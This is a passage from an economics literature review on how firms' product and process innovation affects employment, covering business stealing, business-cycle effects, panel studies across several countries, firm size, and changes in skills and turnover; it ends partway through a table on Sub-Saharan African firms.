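Harrison and colleagues split the sales growth of product innovators into three parts: growth that would have happened anyway, business stealing and market expansion. The survey measures none of these, so they assumed that if nobody had launched a new product, sales of old products would have grown at the same rate in all firms. They also assumed that rivals in the same industry lost all the sales that product innovators took from them.

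In British manufacturing, net sales of product innovators grew by 16.8% in the units that matter for employment, and sales of other firms grew by 12.6%. There were about 2.5 other firms for every product innovator. Suppose that new products did not expand the market at all. Sales in the industry would then have grown at the average of the two rates with or without them:

(16.8 + 2.5 × 12.6) / 3.5 = 13.8%

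Product innovators grew three points faster than this, and under the assumption all three points came from rivals. Harrison and colleagues compare these three points with product innovators' net employment growth of 10.5% (16.8% sales growth minus the 6.3% efficiency trend). Business stealing is therefore a little under 30% of net employment growth. The equivalent share is 20% to 30% across manufacturing and slightly over a third in French and German services, which is the source of the claim that at most a third of the jobs came from competitors.

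If new products did expand the market, by 30% of the growth that old products would have had anyway, the estimate of that underlying growth would fall to 12.7%. Market expansion would account for 3.8 points, and business stealing would fall to 0.3 points. Expansion would then make up about 36% of net employment growth, and between 30% and 40% across manufacturing.

The two "thirds" explain much the same jobs in different ways, so they cannot be added together. The study's introduction calls the third attributed to expansion a minimum, but in the calculation it is the upper end. In manufacturing it can hardly be higher, because the implied business stealing in Spain is already slightly negative, which is impossible. In French and German services, about four points of business stealing remain, so expansion could be larger there.

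New products may add no jobs to the industry even though stolen jobs are less than a third of product innovators' employment growth, because that 10.5% growth includes jobs the innovators would have added without any new product. If new products do not expand the market, every job they bring to the innovator comes from a rival. Harrison and colleagues had no reliable estimate of market expansion.

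The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that all firms faced the same underlying demand. British product innovators may have launched new products because their old markets were weaker. If their old-product sales would have grown five points more slowly than those of other firms, then with no market expansion, business stealing rises from about 3 points to 6.6, or more than 60% of the innovators' net employment growth. If product innovators were instead better-run firms that would have grown faster anyway, business stealing would be lower, perhaps zero.

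### The same method in Italy

Researchers have since applied the equation to several other countries, including Chile and China. Hall and colleagues used it on about 9,500 Italian manufacturers, from three surveys by the bank Mediocredito Centrale that together cover 1995–2003. This lets them compare three periods in one country.

With the same specification as in the four-country study, β was 0.97, 0.94 and 1.06 in the three periods, never measurably different from 1. The estimate of α₁ was −1.7, +0.3 and −0.7, never measurably different from zero. Process innovation does not seem to have displaced much labour in Italy, though these estimates rely on industry prices. In high-technology industries in 1998–2000, β was lower, at 0.88. New products there may have needed less labour or sold at higher prices, and Hall and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

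The efficiency trend was much less stable. Italian manufacturers needed about 3% less labour for the same output of old products in 1995–1997 and 6% less in 1998–2000, but about 2% more in 2001–2003. The increase probably occurred because firms kept staff while demand was weak. If so, the "efficiency" trend partly reflects how busy firms were.

Product innovators contributed 2.4 percentage points to average employment growth in Italy in 1998–2000, compared with 4.8 to 8.0 in the other four countries, partly because only a quarter of Italian manufacturers had new products. Hall and colleagues suggest that rigid labour markets kept Italian firms from turning new processes into higher productivity. They offer little direct evidence for this effect, which would be hard to distinguish from a price problem like the one in Spain.

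### Booms and recessions

The four-country data come from a period of rapid growth, and Harrison and colleagues ask how far their results depend on it. They cite a German study covering 2000–2002 by one of the team, Bettina Peters, that found smaller effects but reached similar overall conclusions. Dachs, Hud and colleagues (2017), in *Employment Effects of Innovations over the Business Cycle*, test this on a much larger sample of 201,691 observations on manufacturers in 26 European countries between 1998 and 2010.

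They sorted each country's survey periods into four phases by GDP growth. In an upturn, growth is positive and rising, and a boom is the last such period before growth slows. In a downturn, growth is positive but falling, and in a recession GDP shrinks. They also added organisational innovation, such as removing a layer of management, as a separate source of displacement.

| Manufacturing in 26 countries, 1998–2010 | Upturn | Boom | Downturn | Recession |
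|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| α₁, process-only innovation (standard error) | −1.7 (0.8) | −0.2 (1.4) | −1.8 (0.9) | −0.2 (1.0) |
| Average employment growth | 5.9% | 8.2% | 3.4% | −4.4% |
| Contribution of efficiency trend, points | −1.5 | −5.7 | −2.8 | +7.3 |
| Contribution of process and organisational innovation | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Contribution of firms without new products | +5.6 | +8.4 | +4.3 | −9.1 |
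| Contribution of product innovators | +2.7 | +5.3 | +2.6 | −2.4 |

β barely moves over the cycle, so the result that new sales need as much labour as old ones does not depend on a boom. The demand for new products held up surprisingly well too. Among product innovators, new products brought in sales worth about 30% of the starting total in recessions, compared with 33% in booms. What collapsed was the demand for their old products, which fell by 37% in recessions. The net contribution of product innovators turned negative as a result.

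Dachs and colleagues conclude that product innovators are more resilient, comparing their contribution to employment growth of −2.4 points with −9.1 points for other firms. That comparison exaggerates the difference because only 27% of the firms had new products. Dividing each contribution by its share of firms gives losses of roughly 9% and 12%. Actual headcount in recessions fell by 2.3% at product innovators and by 5.6% at firms with no innovation of any kind. A gap remains, but firms that could launch a product in a recession may have been healthier to begin with.

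The efficiency trend added 7.3 points to employment in recessions, because firms cut output by much more than they cut staff. Economists call this labour hoarding, and government subsidies for short-time work in 2008–2009 encouraged it. The Italian reversal in 2001–2003 may be a milder case of the same thing.

Dachs and colleagues expected process innovation to displace the most labour in downturns and recessions, when firms are under pressure to cut costs. They found measurable displacement in upturns and, with less certainty, in downturns, at a little under 2%, and none in booms or recessions. The recession result is hard to interpret because new processes may have displaced fewer people, or firms may have kept workers they no longer needed, which delayed the displacement.

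Organisational innovation displaced 2.3% of labour in upturns and 1.4% in downturns. When Dachs and colleagues left it out and used a somewhat larger sample, the estimated displacement from process innovation in upturns rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. Firms often change their organisation and their machines together, so studies that omit organisational change, like the four-country study, may attribute some of its effect to new processes.

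They also estimated the equation separately for firms with fewer than 250 employees and for larger ones. β was close to 1 for both groups in every phase. In upturns, process innovation displaced 3.0% of labour in large firms, while the estimate for smaller firms was 1.2% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. In downturns, only smaller firms showed displacement, estimated at 1.8%, which is also just under twice its standard error. Product innovators' greater resilience in recessions appeared only among smaller firms.

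### Technology, services and the average firm

The same team extended the data to services in *Innovation, Creative Destruction and Structural Change* (Dachs, Hud and colleagues, 2016), which used 361,865 observations and split the economy into high-technology manufacturing, low-technology manufacturing, knowledge-intensive services and other services. New products created the most jobs in high-technology manufacturing, followed by knowledge-intensive services, low-technology manufacturing and other services. Innovation also destroyed the most jobs in high-technology manufacturing. Its net effect on employment was mostly positive, except in manufacturing during recessions. β differed measurably from 1 in only 8 of 64 samples.

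The survey's three-year window is a problem for all these studies. A firm that launches a product in the last month of the survey period has almost no sales from it yet. Dachs and colleagues argue that displacement comes soon after an innovation while price cuts and new sales take longer, so they treat their results as lower bounds. That seems too confident, because the innovator can lose some of the jobs it gained when rivals copy a successful product, and firms may take years to shed staff after installing a machine, particularly where dismissal is difficult.

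Harrison and colleagues roughly checked their results against two studies that follow British and German firms for many years. They read those studies as implying that an innovation raises employment by about 5% in the long run. Their own two-year data gave a gap of 4.8% between innovators and non-innovators. The match is encouraging, but both figures come from comparing innovators with other firms, so they include jobs that innovators took from rivals.

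The averages also describe the typical surviving firm better than they describe an industry. The sample misses firms that closed, and Harrison and colleagues also dropped firms that had merged or split. Each firm counts equally in their averages, so a joinery that grows from 10 to 15 people raises average growth as much as a car maker that grows from 10,000 to 15,000.

Dachs and colleagues show how much average employment growth among surveyed firms can differ from the change in total employment. In their data the average high-technology manufacturer grew by 3.8% over two years, and the median firm did not grow. According to the EU's labour force survey, which covers workers rather than firms, employment in high-technology manufacturing fell by an average of 2.9% per two-year period between 2000 and 2010. In low-technology manufacturing the average firm grew by 3.0%, while total employment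 fell by 1.4%.

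## Studies that follow firms over time: results by firm size and sector

Most innovation surveys record two employment figures per firm, about two years apart. Panel studies follow the same firms every year, sometimes for decades, so they can show how long an innovation takes to affect employment and how long the effect lasts. They also offer better ways to deal with reverse causation, the possibility that firms innovate because they are growing.

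### Comparing a firm with itself

A furniture maker may launch more new chairs and employ more people than its neighbour because it has better managers. If the managers stay, a researcher can remove their influence by comparing the firm's employment before and after it innovates.

Firms also adjust slowly, because hiring and dismissing people costs money, so this year's employment depends heavily on last year's. Lachenmaier and Rottmann (2010), in *Effects of innovation on employment*, allow for this in a study of German manufacturers from 1982 to 2002. Their equation is:

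nₜ = ρ₁nₜ₋₁ + ρ₂nₜ₋₂ + a₀Pₜ + a₁Pₜ₋₁ + a₂Pₜ₋₂ + b₀Rₜ + b₁Rₜ₋₁ + b₂Rₜ₋₂ + controls + f + eₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nₜ | The logarithm of the firm's employment in year t, so that small changes are percentage changes |
| ρ₁, ρ₂ | How much of the employment level carries over from one and two years earlier |
| P, R | 1 if the firm introduced a product (P) or process (R) innovation in that year, 0 otherwise |
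| a, b | The effects of product and process innovation in the same year and one and two years later |
| controls | Average wages and output in the firm's industry, and the calendar year |
| f | Everything about the firm that stays the same |
| eₜ | Unexpected events |

Looking at changes from one year to the next removes f, the firm's fixed characteristics, but it does not remove reverse causation. If orders jump in 1996, a firm may hire people and buy a cutting line in the same year. Lachenmaier and Rottmann therefore predict the change in innovation in 1996 from what the firm did in 1994 and earlier, and use only the predicted part. An unexpected jump in orders in 1996 cannot have caused a launch in 1994. The method fails if firms expect the jump. For example, a furniture maker that learned in 1994 of a hotel chain's plans for 1996 might have launched a new chair for that reason.

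They also tested the assumption that firms choose their innovations before deciding how many people to employ, and rejected it, though only narrowly. Firms seem to decide on both together, so a simple comparison of innovators with other firms could mislead.

The estimated long-run effect depends heavily on the statistical technique. The sum of ρ₁ and ρ₂ is 0.98 in an ordinary regression, 0.38 when each firm's average is subtracted from its own figures, and 0.84 with the technique Lachenmaier and Rottmann prefer, which combines information on changes and on levels. An innovation effect of 1% that recurred every year would build up to about 1.6% if the sum were 0.38 and about 6% if it were 0.84. An ordinary regression is known to overstate the sum, and subtracting averages to understate it, so a value in between is plausible. Even so, long-run effects from such studies are much less certain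 than short-run ones.

Comparing a firm with itself removes lasting differences in size between firms, but not lasting differences in growth. In the German data, the 197 firms that innovated every year grew by 2.5% a year on average, while the 191 that never innovated shrank by 2.3%. If some firms are growing for other reasons, the estimated effect of innovation may include part of that growth.

### Major innovations in British firms

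Van Reenen applied methods of this kind to 598 British manufacturers listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1976 and 1982. He measured innovation using a count of major innovations from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, rather than by asking firms. Innovation still had a positive effect on employment after he allowed for fixed differences between firms, slow adjustment and reverse causation.

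Van Reenen's *Employment, Innovation and Union Bargaining Models*, which concentrates on unionised firms, estimates that innovation raised employment by 9–12% in the short run and by up to 40% in the long run.

These effects are much larger than those in later studies, probably because the count includes only major innovations. According to Harrison and colleagues, only about a quarter of van Reenen's firms had one. The result therefore rests on roughly 150 large firms and provides little evidence about cases such as a furniture maker that buys a cutting line.

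Harrison and colleagues report that when van Reenen counted product and process innovations separately, the estimated effect of process innovations on employment became negative, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Greenan and Guellec (2000), in *Technological Innovation and Employment Reallocation*, describe his process effect as positive but smaller than the product effect. In both accounts, product innovation had the more positive effect on employment.

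### Product and process innovation in German firms

Lachenmaier and Rottmann's data come from a yearly survey by the Ifo Institute in Munich, which asks manufacturers whether they introduced a product or process innovation in the previous year. Their method requires at least six answers in a row from each firm, which cut the sample from 6,817 firms to 1,073. The remaining firms are somewhat larger, with a median of 129 employees compared with 100. They also survived and kept answering, so the study misses jobs lost in closures.

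| Effect on employment, per cent (standard error in brackets) | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product innovation | −0.1 (3.9) | +1.4 (1.3) | +1.5 (0.8) |
| Process innovation | +3.4 (3.3) | +2.3 (0.9) | +1.6 (0.7) |

Each of these figures is the new effect in that year, on top of whatever carries over from the year before. When Lachenmaier and Rottmann dropped the imprecise same-year effects, the other estimates hardly changed. Without them, a single process innovation raises employment by 2.4% after one year and 3.4% after two, and the gain fades to about 2.4% after five. A product innovation adds 1.6% after one year, 2.6% after two and 1.8% after five. At the median firm, the gain peaks at about four jobs for a process innovation and three for a product innovation.

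Lachenmaier and Rottmann were surprised that process innovation had a larger effect on employment than product innovation. They suggest that firms passed their savings on to customers and sold more. But the difference is small compared with the margins of error, so it is safer to conclude that process innovation had at least as large an effect as product innovation in these firms.

The yes-or-no question may also understate the effect of new products, because it counts a minor improvement the same as a bestseller. When Lachenmaier and Rottmann counted only new products that came with a patent application, employment rose by more than 20% in the same year. That is implausibly large for a typical launch, and such firms may have been expanding already. Still, it suggests that important new products affect employment much more than average ones do. The effect of product innovation shrank over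 the two decades and had almost vanished by 2002, while the effect of process innovation showed no such trend.

Dachs and colleagues argued that job losses come soon after an innovation and offsetting gains come later. If so, employment should fall in the year a firm introduces a new process. The estimate for that year is positive, but its margin of error includes a fall of 3%.

Harrison and colleagues took a long-run employment gain of about 5% per innovation from the British and German studies. That figure comes from one equation that summarizes ten regressions. In the equation, 70% of the employment level carries over each year, and an innovation adds 1.5% in its own year and in each of the next two. A single innovation therefore raises employment by at most 3.3%, after two years, and the gain fades afterwards. The 5% is the lasting difference in employment between a firm that innovates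 every third year and one that never does.

### Displacement and demand in one coefficient

Harrison and colleagues object that regressions like these cannot separate displacement from compensation, because that requires data on the firm's own output. Lachenmaier and Rottmann had only industry output, and van Reenen had a crude measure of capital. The coefficient on process innovation therefore combines the negative displacement effect with the positive compensation effect, and its sign can change from sample to sample.

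*Industrial Innovation, Labour Productivity, Sales and Employment* (Woltjer, van Galen and Logatcheva, 2019) estimates the effect of innovation on sales, sales per worker and employment. It uses 8,210 responses from Dutch manufacturers in four rounds of the Community Innovation Survey, covering 2002 to 2010. Employment growth is roughly sales growth minus growth in sales per worker, so the three estimates can be checked against one another.

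We can make a similar split for three other countries using figures from Harrison and colleagues, by taking how much faster sales grew at process-only innovators than at non-innovators and subtracting the displacement they estimated.

| Process-only innovators compared with non-innovators, percentage points | Extra sales growth | Labour saved | Net effect on employment growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1998–2000 | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
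| Germany, 1998–2000 | 9.6 | 6.2 | +3.4 |
| UK, 1998–2000 | 4.9 | 3.5 | +1.4 |
| Netherlands, 2002–2010 | 5.3 | 2.4 | +2.9 |

Process innovation can displace substantial labour even when its net effect on employment is positive. The German panel result of 3.4% after two years could easily combine a labour saving of 6% with a larger gain from higher sales. The net effect is also much smaller than the gain from sales, and for British process innovators it would have been negative if sales had grown by two points less. According to Woltjer and colleagues, an earlier Dutch study by Klomp and Van Leeuwen (2001) found that sales of new products raised total sales by less than they raised labour productivity, so the estimated effect on employment was negative, though only weakly significant.

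The blended figure is still useful for showing whether a firm employs more people after introducing a new process. Panel studies can estimate this net effect better than a single survey round can. However, the net effect is a poor guide to what would happen in another country or a weaker market.

A weakness of the Dutch estimates is that product innovators showed clear gains only after Woltjer and colleagues adjusted for industry, year, firm size, starting productivity and whether the firm sold abroad. In the raw averages, process-only innovators increased employment by 1.8 points more than non-innovators, and product innovators did no better than non-innovators. After the adjustments, firms with new products but no new process gained 2.0 points, and firms with both gained 2.5.

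Woltjer and colleagues' argument that they need no instrument is doubtful, because managers' estimates of new-product sales are rough and growing sales may prompt innovation. They also ran a version that compares each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in growth between firms. This version lost 70% of the observations, and its estimates were similar but much less precise.

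The Dutch data suggest that only about 13% of new-product sales added to the firm's total sales, while the rest replaced sales of its old products. This is plausible because many "new" products are improved versions of something the firm already sold. However, errors in the reported share of new products would make the 13% figure too low. In Germany in 1998–2000, old-product sales fell by an amount equal to about half of new-product sales.

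### When a gain for the firm is a loss for its rivals

Greenan and Guellec studied 15,186 French manufacturers with at least 20 employees. They combined yearly employment data with a 1991 survey of innovation over the whole of 1986–1990. Innovating firms created more jobs than others, and process innovation created more jobs than product innovation, as in Germany.

In the study's comparison of 37 industries, the order reversed. Industries where more of the workforce was in firms with product innovations created more jobs and destroyed fewer. Industries with more process innovation destroyed more jobs and had lower net employment growth, though the estimate for net growth was not statistically significant.

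Business stealing probably explains the reversal, because a lower price may mainly take customers from rivals, while a new product is more likely to expand the market. Large shifts between firms were possible in French manufacturing, where total employment fell by 1.3% a year between 1985 and 1991 while jobs equal to 16.2% of employment moved between firms each year.

Greenan and Guellec found that industries with more innovation, whether product or process, had higher net job growth. Some later authors mistakenly cite the study as evidence that innovation as a whole reduces employment in an industry.

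Growing industries may also attract more new products. To account for this, Greenan and Guellec added the growth of French demand for each industry's goods between 1977 and 1994 to their analysis. Young industries with fast-growing demand did create more jobs, but an emphasis on product innovation still went with higher job growth. Because they treated innovation as given, they could not establish the direction of cause. The survey also left out firms that had closed by 1991.

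The French result limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the German and Dutch ones. Even if a study accurately measures the jobs a firm gains from process innovation, those gains may be largely jobs that its rivals lost.

### Research spending, new machinery and technology level

Pellegrino, Piva and Vivarelli (2018) argue in *Beyond R&D* that many panel studies are too optimistic about jobs because they measure innovation by research spending. Research leads mainly to new products, whereas firms usually get labour-saving processes by buying new machines. For example, a furniture maker may buy a cutting line without doing any research.

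One study used a Spanish survey that asks manufacturers how much they spent on research and how much on machinery bought specifically to introduce new or improved products or processes. The analysis covers 517 firms between 2002 and 2013. All of them had invested in both research and such machinery at some point, so the study does not compare innovators with firms that never innovate.

| Effect on employment of 10% more spending, per cent | Research, two years later | Innovative machinery, one year later |
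|---|---|---|
| All firms | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| High-technology firms | +0.16 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Low-technology firms | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Firms with more than 200 employees | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Smaller firms | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.06 |

Research spending raised employment only in high-technology industries, and spending on innovative machinery reduced it only in smaller firms. Both effects are small at first, but they accumulate if the firm keeps up the higher spending, because most of each year's employment carries over to the next. A permanent 10% rise in research spending would eventually raise employment in high-technology firms by about 1.3%, and the same rise in spending on innovative machinery would eventually reduce it in smaller firms by about 0.4%.

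Unlike the German studies, Pellegrino and colleagues hold the firm's own value added constant, so they estimate how many people a firm employs for a given output. This is closer to displacement than to the total effect, because it leaves out most jobs that come from extra sales. Holding value added constant also makes the research result harder to interpret. If high-technology firms employ more people for the same output after spending more on research, some of the extra staff may be the researchers.

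The equation behind the machinery result also includes the firm's total investment, which presumably covers innovative machinery too. In smaller firms, higher total investment went with more jobs, and a 10% increase in both total investment and investment in innovative machinery would raise employment by about 0.16%. The evidence therefore suggests that small firms lose jobs when they shift investment towards innovative machines, rather than whenever they buy one.

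#### High-technology and low-technology industries

Other samples also show that research has a stronger effect on employment in high-technology industries. Pellegrino and colleagues report that Bogliacino, Piva and Vivarelli (2012) studied 677 European firms between 1990 and 2008 and found that research raised employment in services and high-technology manufacturing, but not in traditional manufacturing. In a working paper, Piva and co-authors warn policymakers not to expect job gains from more research in most industrial sectors. These studies share authors and use similar methods, so they are not fully independent.

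Pellegrino and colleagues report that Yang and Lin (2008) followed 492 firms on the Taiwan Stock Exchange between 1999 and 2003. Process patents were associated with higher employment across the whole sample, but with lower employment in industries that do little research. New processes therefore seem more likely to reduce employment where firms rarely introduce new products.

In the German panel, Lachenmaier and Rottmann estimated separate effects for makers of computers, communications equipment and precision instruments, and could not distinguish them from the effects in other industries. But only 75 of the 1,073 firms belonged to that group, and the margins of error were several times larger than the main effects, so the study could have missed a difference as large as the Spanish one. The result was similar with a broader definition that includes machinery and vehicles, which is somewhat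 stronger evidence against a large gap.

The type of innovation may also matter. The high-technology advantage is clearest for research spending, while the German study asked about innovations that firms had introduced. Dachs and colleagues also used introduced innovations and found both the largest gains and the largest losses in high-technology manufacturing. The larger gross gains seem well established, but it is less clear whether high-technology firms also have a larger net gain.

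#### Services

Evidence on services comes mostly from innovation surveys, because the long panels cover manufacturing. Riley, Peters and Siedschlag (2013) applied Harrison and colleagues' equation to service firms in 20 European countries for 2006–2008 and to a panel of service industries for 1998–2008. They found that product innovation significantly raised employment, as in the four-country study.

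Evidence that new processes displace workers is harder to find. Harrison and colleagues found none in services, though their estimates were imprecise. According to Pellegrino and colleagues, Evangelista and Vezzani (2012) used survey data for six European countries to separate the direct effect of process innovation on jobs from its effect through sales. They found no statistically significant direct displacement. These results may partly reflect the fact that the surveys do not measure how large a process change is.

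### Small and large firms

Product innovation is likely to have a larger percentage effect on employment in small firms. If a furniture maker with 60 employees adds ten people to make a new chair, it grows by 17%. If a manufacturer with 10,000 employees does the same, it grows by 0.1%, though both would be counted as product innovators in a survey. A large firm can also move workers from one product to another without changing its headcount.

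Greenan and Guellec randomly merged French firms with 10 to 19 employees into imaginary larger firms, each made up of as many as 100 firms. The measured rates of job creation and destruction fell steadily with size because job gains in some of the combined firms cancelled losses in others. Rates in real firms also fell with size, but less steeply, so large firms seem to reshuffle jobs more actively than the raw figures suggest.

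The German evidence fits this expectation. The earlier paper *Employment Effects of Innovation at the Firm Level* (Lachenmaier and Rottmann, 2006) used the same survey with a simpler method that did not allow for slow adjustment. It found positive effects for both types of innovation, slightly larger for process innovation and stronger in small firms. It also found differences between East and West Germany, which were no longer statistically significant in the later study. The later study did not estimate separate effects by firm size, so it does not show whether the small-firm advantage would hold under the better method.

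The Spanish finding that new machinery reduces employment in smaller firms is compatible with the German figures. The German figures include jobs from extra sales, and the Spanish ones mostly leave them out. A small firm may need fewer people to produce its old output and still grow because it sells more.

The Spanish evidence for a difference by firm size is also weaker than it looks. The estimated effect of a 10% rise in machinery spending on employment was −0.06% in smaller firms and −0.02% in larger ones. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is roughly as large as its margin of error, so larger firms may also lose jobs to new machines.

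The evidence for greater displacement in small firms comes from one Spanish sample. In the European survey data, the displacement that Dachs and colleagues found switched between large and smaller firms over the business cycle. The larger net gain in small firms has broader support, since Woltjer and colleagues cite a 1962 study by Mansfield that found innovation raised the growth of smaller firms more. Part of the difference is probably arithmetic, because each added job is a larger percentage increase in a small firm.

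### Fast-growing and shrinking firms

Average effects can also hide differences between firms of the same size. Some researchers use quantile regression, which compares innovators with other firms at several points in the ranking of growth rates, such as the fastest or slowest tenth. Coad and Rao (2011), as described by Pellegrino and colleagues, used this method to study American high-technology manufacturing between 1963 and 2002, measuring innovation by combining research spending and patents. Innovation was associated with higher employment, most strongly among the fastest-growing firms.

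Woltjer and colleagues list several other studies that found the same pattern for research spending. They also cite Zimmermann (2009), who found that process innovation raised employment more in fast-growing small and medium-sized firms than in slow-growing or declining ones. This difference between fast-growing and other firms recurs more consistently across samples than any other.

The results are easy to misread because the studies sort firms by how much they grew, which is the outcome that innovation is supposed to affect. Suppose that 100 furniture makers each launch a chair, and five of the chairs sell extremely well while the other 95 barely sell. Innovators will then stand out at the top of the growth ranking and look ordinary in the middle. This may only mean that a few launches succeed and that nobody knows in advance which ones. It does not mean that launching a chair works better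 for a firm that is already growing fast.

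## Which workers gain and lose when firms innovate

The studies so far count a firm's employees without recording who they are. A firm can replace much of its staff while its headcount hardly changes.

Suppose the furniture maker's new chair sells less well than it hoped. The firm still needs fewer sawyers because of the cutting line, and it still hires designers, a technician for the machine and more sales staff. Only the jobs in the third row below need a degree. Skilled work is often defined as work that needs a degree, so by that definition even a very good sawyer does not count as skilled.

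| | Start of year | Leave | Join | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyers | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Assemblers and finishers | 38 | 3 | 5 | 40 |
| Designers, technicians and sales staff | 10 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 13 | 61 |

An innovation survey would record one extra job, but the skilled share of the workforce rose from 17% to 28%, and the number of low-skilled jobs fell from 50 to 44. Some workers may also have lost pay or work. The table doesn't show whether the eight sawyers retired, found similar jobs at another joinery or spent a year unemployed.

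An innovation can raise the skilled share of a firm's workforce, reduce its number of low-skilled jobs, or put individual workers out of work. Each can happen without the others, though people often treat them as one claim. A firm that keeps its sawyers and hires designers raises its skilled share without cutting low-skilled jobs. If a firm instead replaces eight sawyers with eight machine operators, and none of the sixteen has a degree, its skilled share and number of low-skilled jobs stay the same, but eight people still have to look for work.

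The claims also need different data. A firm can report how many of its staff have degrees, but to find out what happened to the sawyers, a researcher has to follow them after they leave, usually through tax or social security records.

### Turnover in innovating firms

Churning is turnover beyond what a firm needs to reach its new size. Economists measure it by adding hires and exits and subtracting the net change in headcount. The furniture maker had 25 hires and exits in total but grew by only one worker, so 24 of the 25, or 96%, were churning.

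Di Cintio and Grassi (2026), in *Innovation and Employment Churning*, calculated this share for Italian manufacturers between 1998 and 2006, using 2,999 observations from the same bank survey as Hall and colleagues. The first three rows below are based on their figures.

| Italian manufacturers, 1998–2006 | No innovation | Product only | Process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount grew | 43% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
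| Headcount did not change | 33% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Headcount fell | 24% | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| Churning share, firms that grew or did not change | 69% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| Churning share, firms that shrank or did not change | 74% | 65% | 69% | 73% |

In all these groups, at least 60% of hires and exits were churning, so changes in headcount don't show most of the movement in and out of these firms.

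After adjusting for firm size, age, industry, region and investment, Di Cintio and Grassi conclude that product and process innovation both raise job creation and reduce job destruction and churning, while research spending does the opposite. The result for job creation fits the raw averages, and the estimate is largest for product innovation.

The result for job destruction is doubtful. In the raw averages, firms with only a product or only a process innovation cut slightly more jobs than non-innovators, at 4.1% of staff against 3.5%. Di Cintio and Grassi list these rates as negative numbers. If they also use negative numbers in their regressions, the negative coefficients on innovation mean more job destruction. In that case, innovators grow and shrink more often than non-innovators, as the table suggests, and firms that do research have steadier headcounts.

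The lower churning share at innovators may also be largely due to how the share is calculated. In a firm whose headcount does not change, every hire replaces somebody, so any turnover gives a churning share of 100%. A third of non-innovators had unchanged headcount, compared with about a quarter of innovators. Growth also lowers the share. A firm with 10 exits and 15 hires has a churning share of 80%. With 25 hires, its share would be 57%, even though it replaced the same number of people.

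Di Cintio and Grassi cite two older studies that found more turnover. Bauer and Bender (2004) found that new technology and organisational change raised hiring in German workplaces and raised separations even more. Askenazy and Galbis (2007) found that information technology raised turnover in French workplaces, particularly among less skilled workers. Both studies looked at narrower changes than "any new process", which may be why they found clearer effects.

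The Italian survey does not break down hires and exits by skill or separate dismissals from resignations, so it cannot support any of the three claims about workers. It shows only that firms could be replacing many workers while their headcount stays stable.

### Does the skilled share rise?

Evidence from Ecuador links new products to a more educated workforce. In *The Role of Innovation in Employment Growth, Skills Demand, and Wages*, Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno (2023) used a national innovation survey of 2,437 firms for 2009–2011. They applied Harrison and colleagues' equation to employment growth and compared the share of staff with higher education across firms.

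Among product innovators, sales of new products averaged 60% of the firm's starting total sales. At a firm with new-product sales at that level, the estimated skilled share of staff was about 28% higher than at a similar firm with none, for example nearly 26% instead of 20%. For process innovators, the estimated share was about 20% lower, for example 16% instead of 20%.

Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno suggest that process innovation in Ecuador mostly improves simple, repetitive work, so firms need fewer skills afterwards. They also suggest that product innovators may hire the skilled workers whom other firms let go. They did not follow any workers, so this is a conjecture.

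A more basic problem is that the survey recorded education only in 2011, so the estimates compare firms at one date and cannot show whether a firm's skilled share rose or fell after it innovated. Firms that make simple goods in large volumes may have had few graduates all along and may also be the most likely to buy new machinery. The estimates are consistent with the claim that product innovation raises the skilled share, but they do not establish that the share changed. They also do not show whether low-skilled jobs disappeared, because hiring skilled workers can raise the share even if no low-skilled jobs are lost.

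Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno report that De Elejalde and co-authors (2015) found that product innovation also favoured skilled workers in Argentina. Process innovation had no effect on skills there, whereas it had a negative effect in the other country.

Organisational change may do more to raise workers' skills than new products or processes do. Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno summarise several European studies that reached this conclusion, including work by Piva and Vivarelli on Italy and by Caroli and Van Reenen on France and the UK. This is plausible. For example, a furniture maker that removes a layer of supervisors and lets each team plan its own week needs people who can plan, while one that buys a new saw may not.

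As with displacement, a study that covers only machines may attribute some of the effect of reorganisation to them. In Ecuador, however, organisational innovation had no statistically significant effect on the skilled share.

#### Pay in innovative firms

Rochina Barrachina and Rodríguez Moreno also report that innovative firms pay more. For this they had to use a different source, the 2010 economic census, which covers 126,737 firms. The census records research spending but not innovations, so they could not separate product from process innovation.

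Firms that did research paid about 2.3 times as much per worker as other firms, after adjusting for size and for whether the industry was knowledge-intensive. Research is unlikely to raise everyone's pay that much, so most of the gap probably arises because these firms employ more higher-paid workers, such as engineers, who would earn more at any firm. Average wages also don't show whether a given worker's pay went up.

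#### Regions with more patents

The link between innovation and skilled work also appears across regions. The Kiel Institute's *Innovation Creates Jobs but Can Increase Inequality* summarises a study of patents and employment in 272 European regions between 2011 and 2021. Employment grew faster in regions with higher-quality patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. The gains were largest in manufacturing, among highly skilled workers, and among workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Regions whose research was concentrated in a few fields gained less.

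Regional data capture some effects that firm surveys miss, such as jobs that a successful firm takes from a rival in the same region, but not jobs taken from rivals elsewhere. They also cannot show whether existing residents became engineers or engineers moved in.

The Kiel Institute describes the result as worsening inequality. Inequality worsens if skilled workers gain more than others, even if the others lose nothing. The study supports the claim that the skilled share rises, but it does not show whether the number of low-skilled jobs rose or fell.

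### Do low-skilled jobs disappear?

In Sub-Saharan Africa, firms with new processes employ more unskilled workers than similar firms without them. Asiamah, Radicic and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Heterogeneity and Employment Structure in Sub-Saharan African Firms*, studied 5,092 firms in ten countries, using World Bank surveys from 2013–2014. They looked at five types of innovation:

- product innovation
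- process innovation
- organisational innovation
- incremental innovation, meaning small improvements to existing products or processes
- radical innovation, meaning a product that is new to the firm's main market

A firm can report several types at once.

They compared each innovator with a weighted average of non-innovators that were similar in size, age, industry, country, exports and ownership. In the table, "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

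| Employment at innovators relative to similar non-innovators | Permanent | Temporary | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
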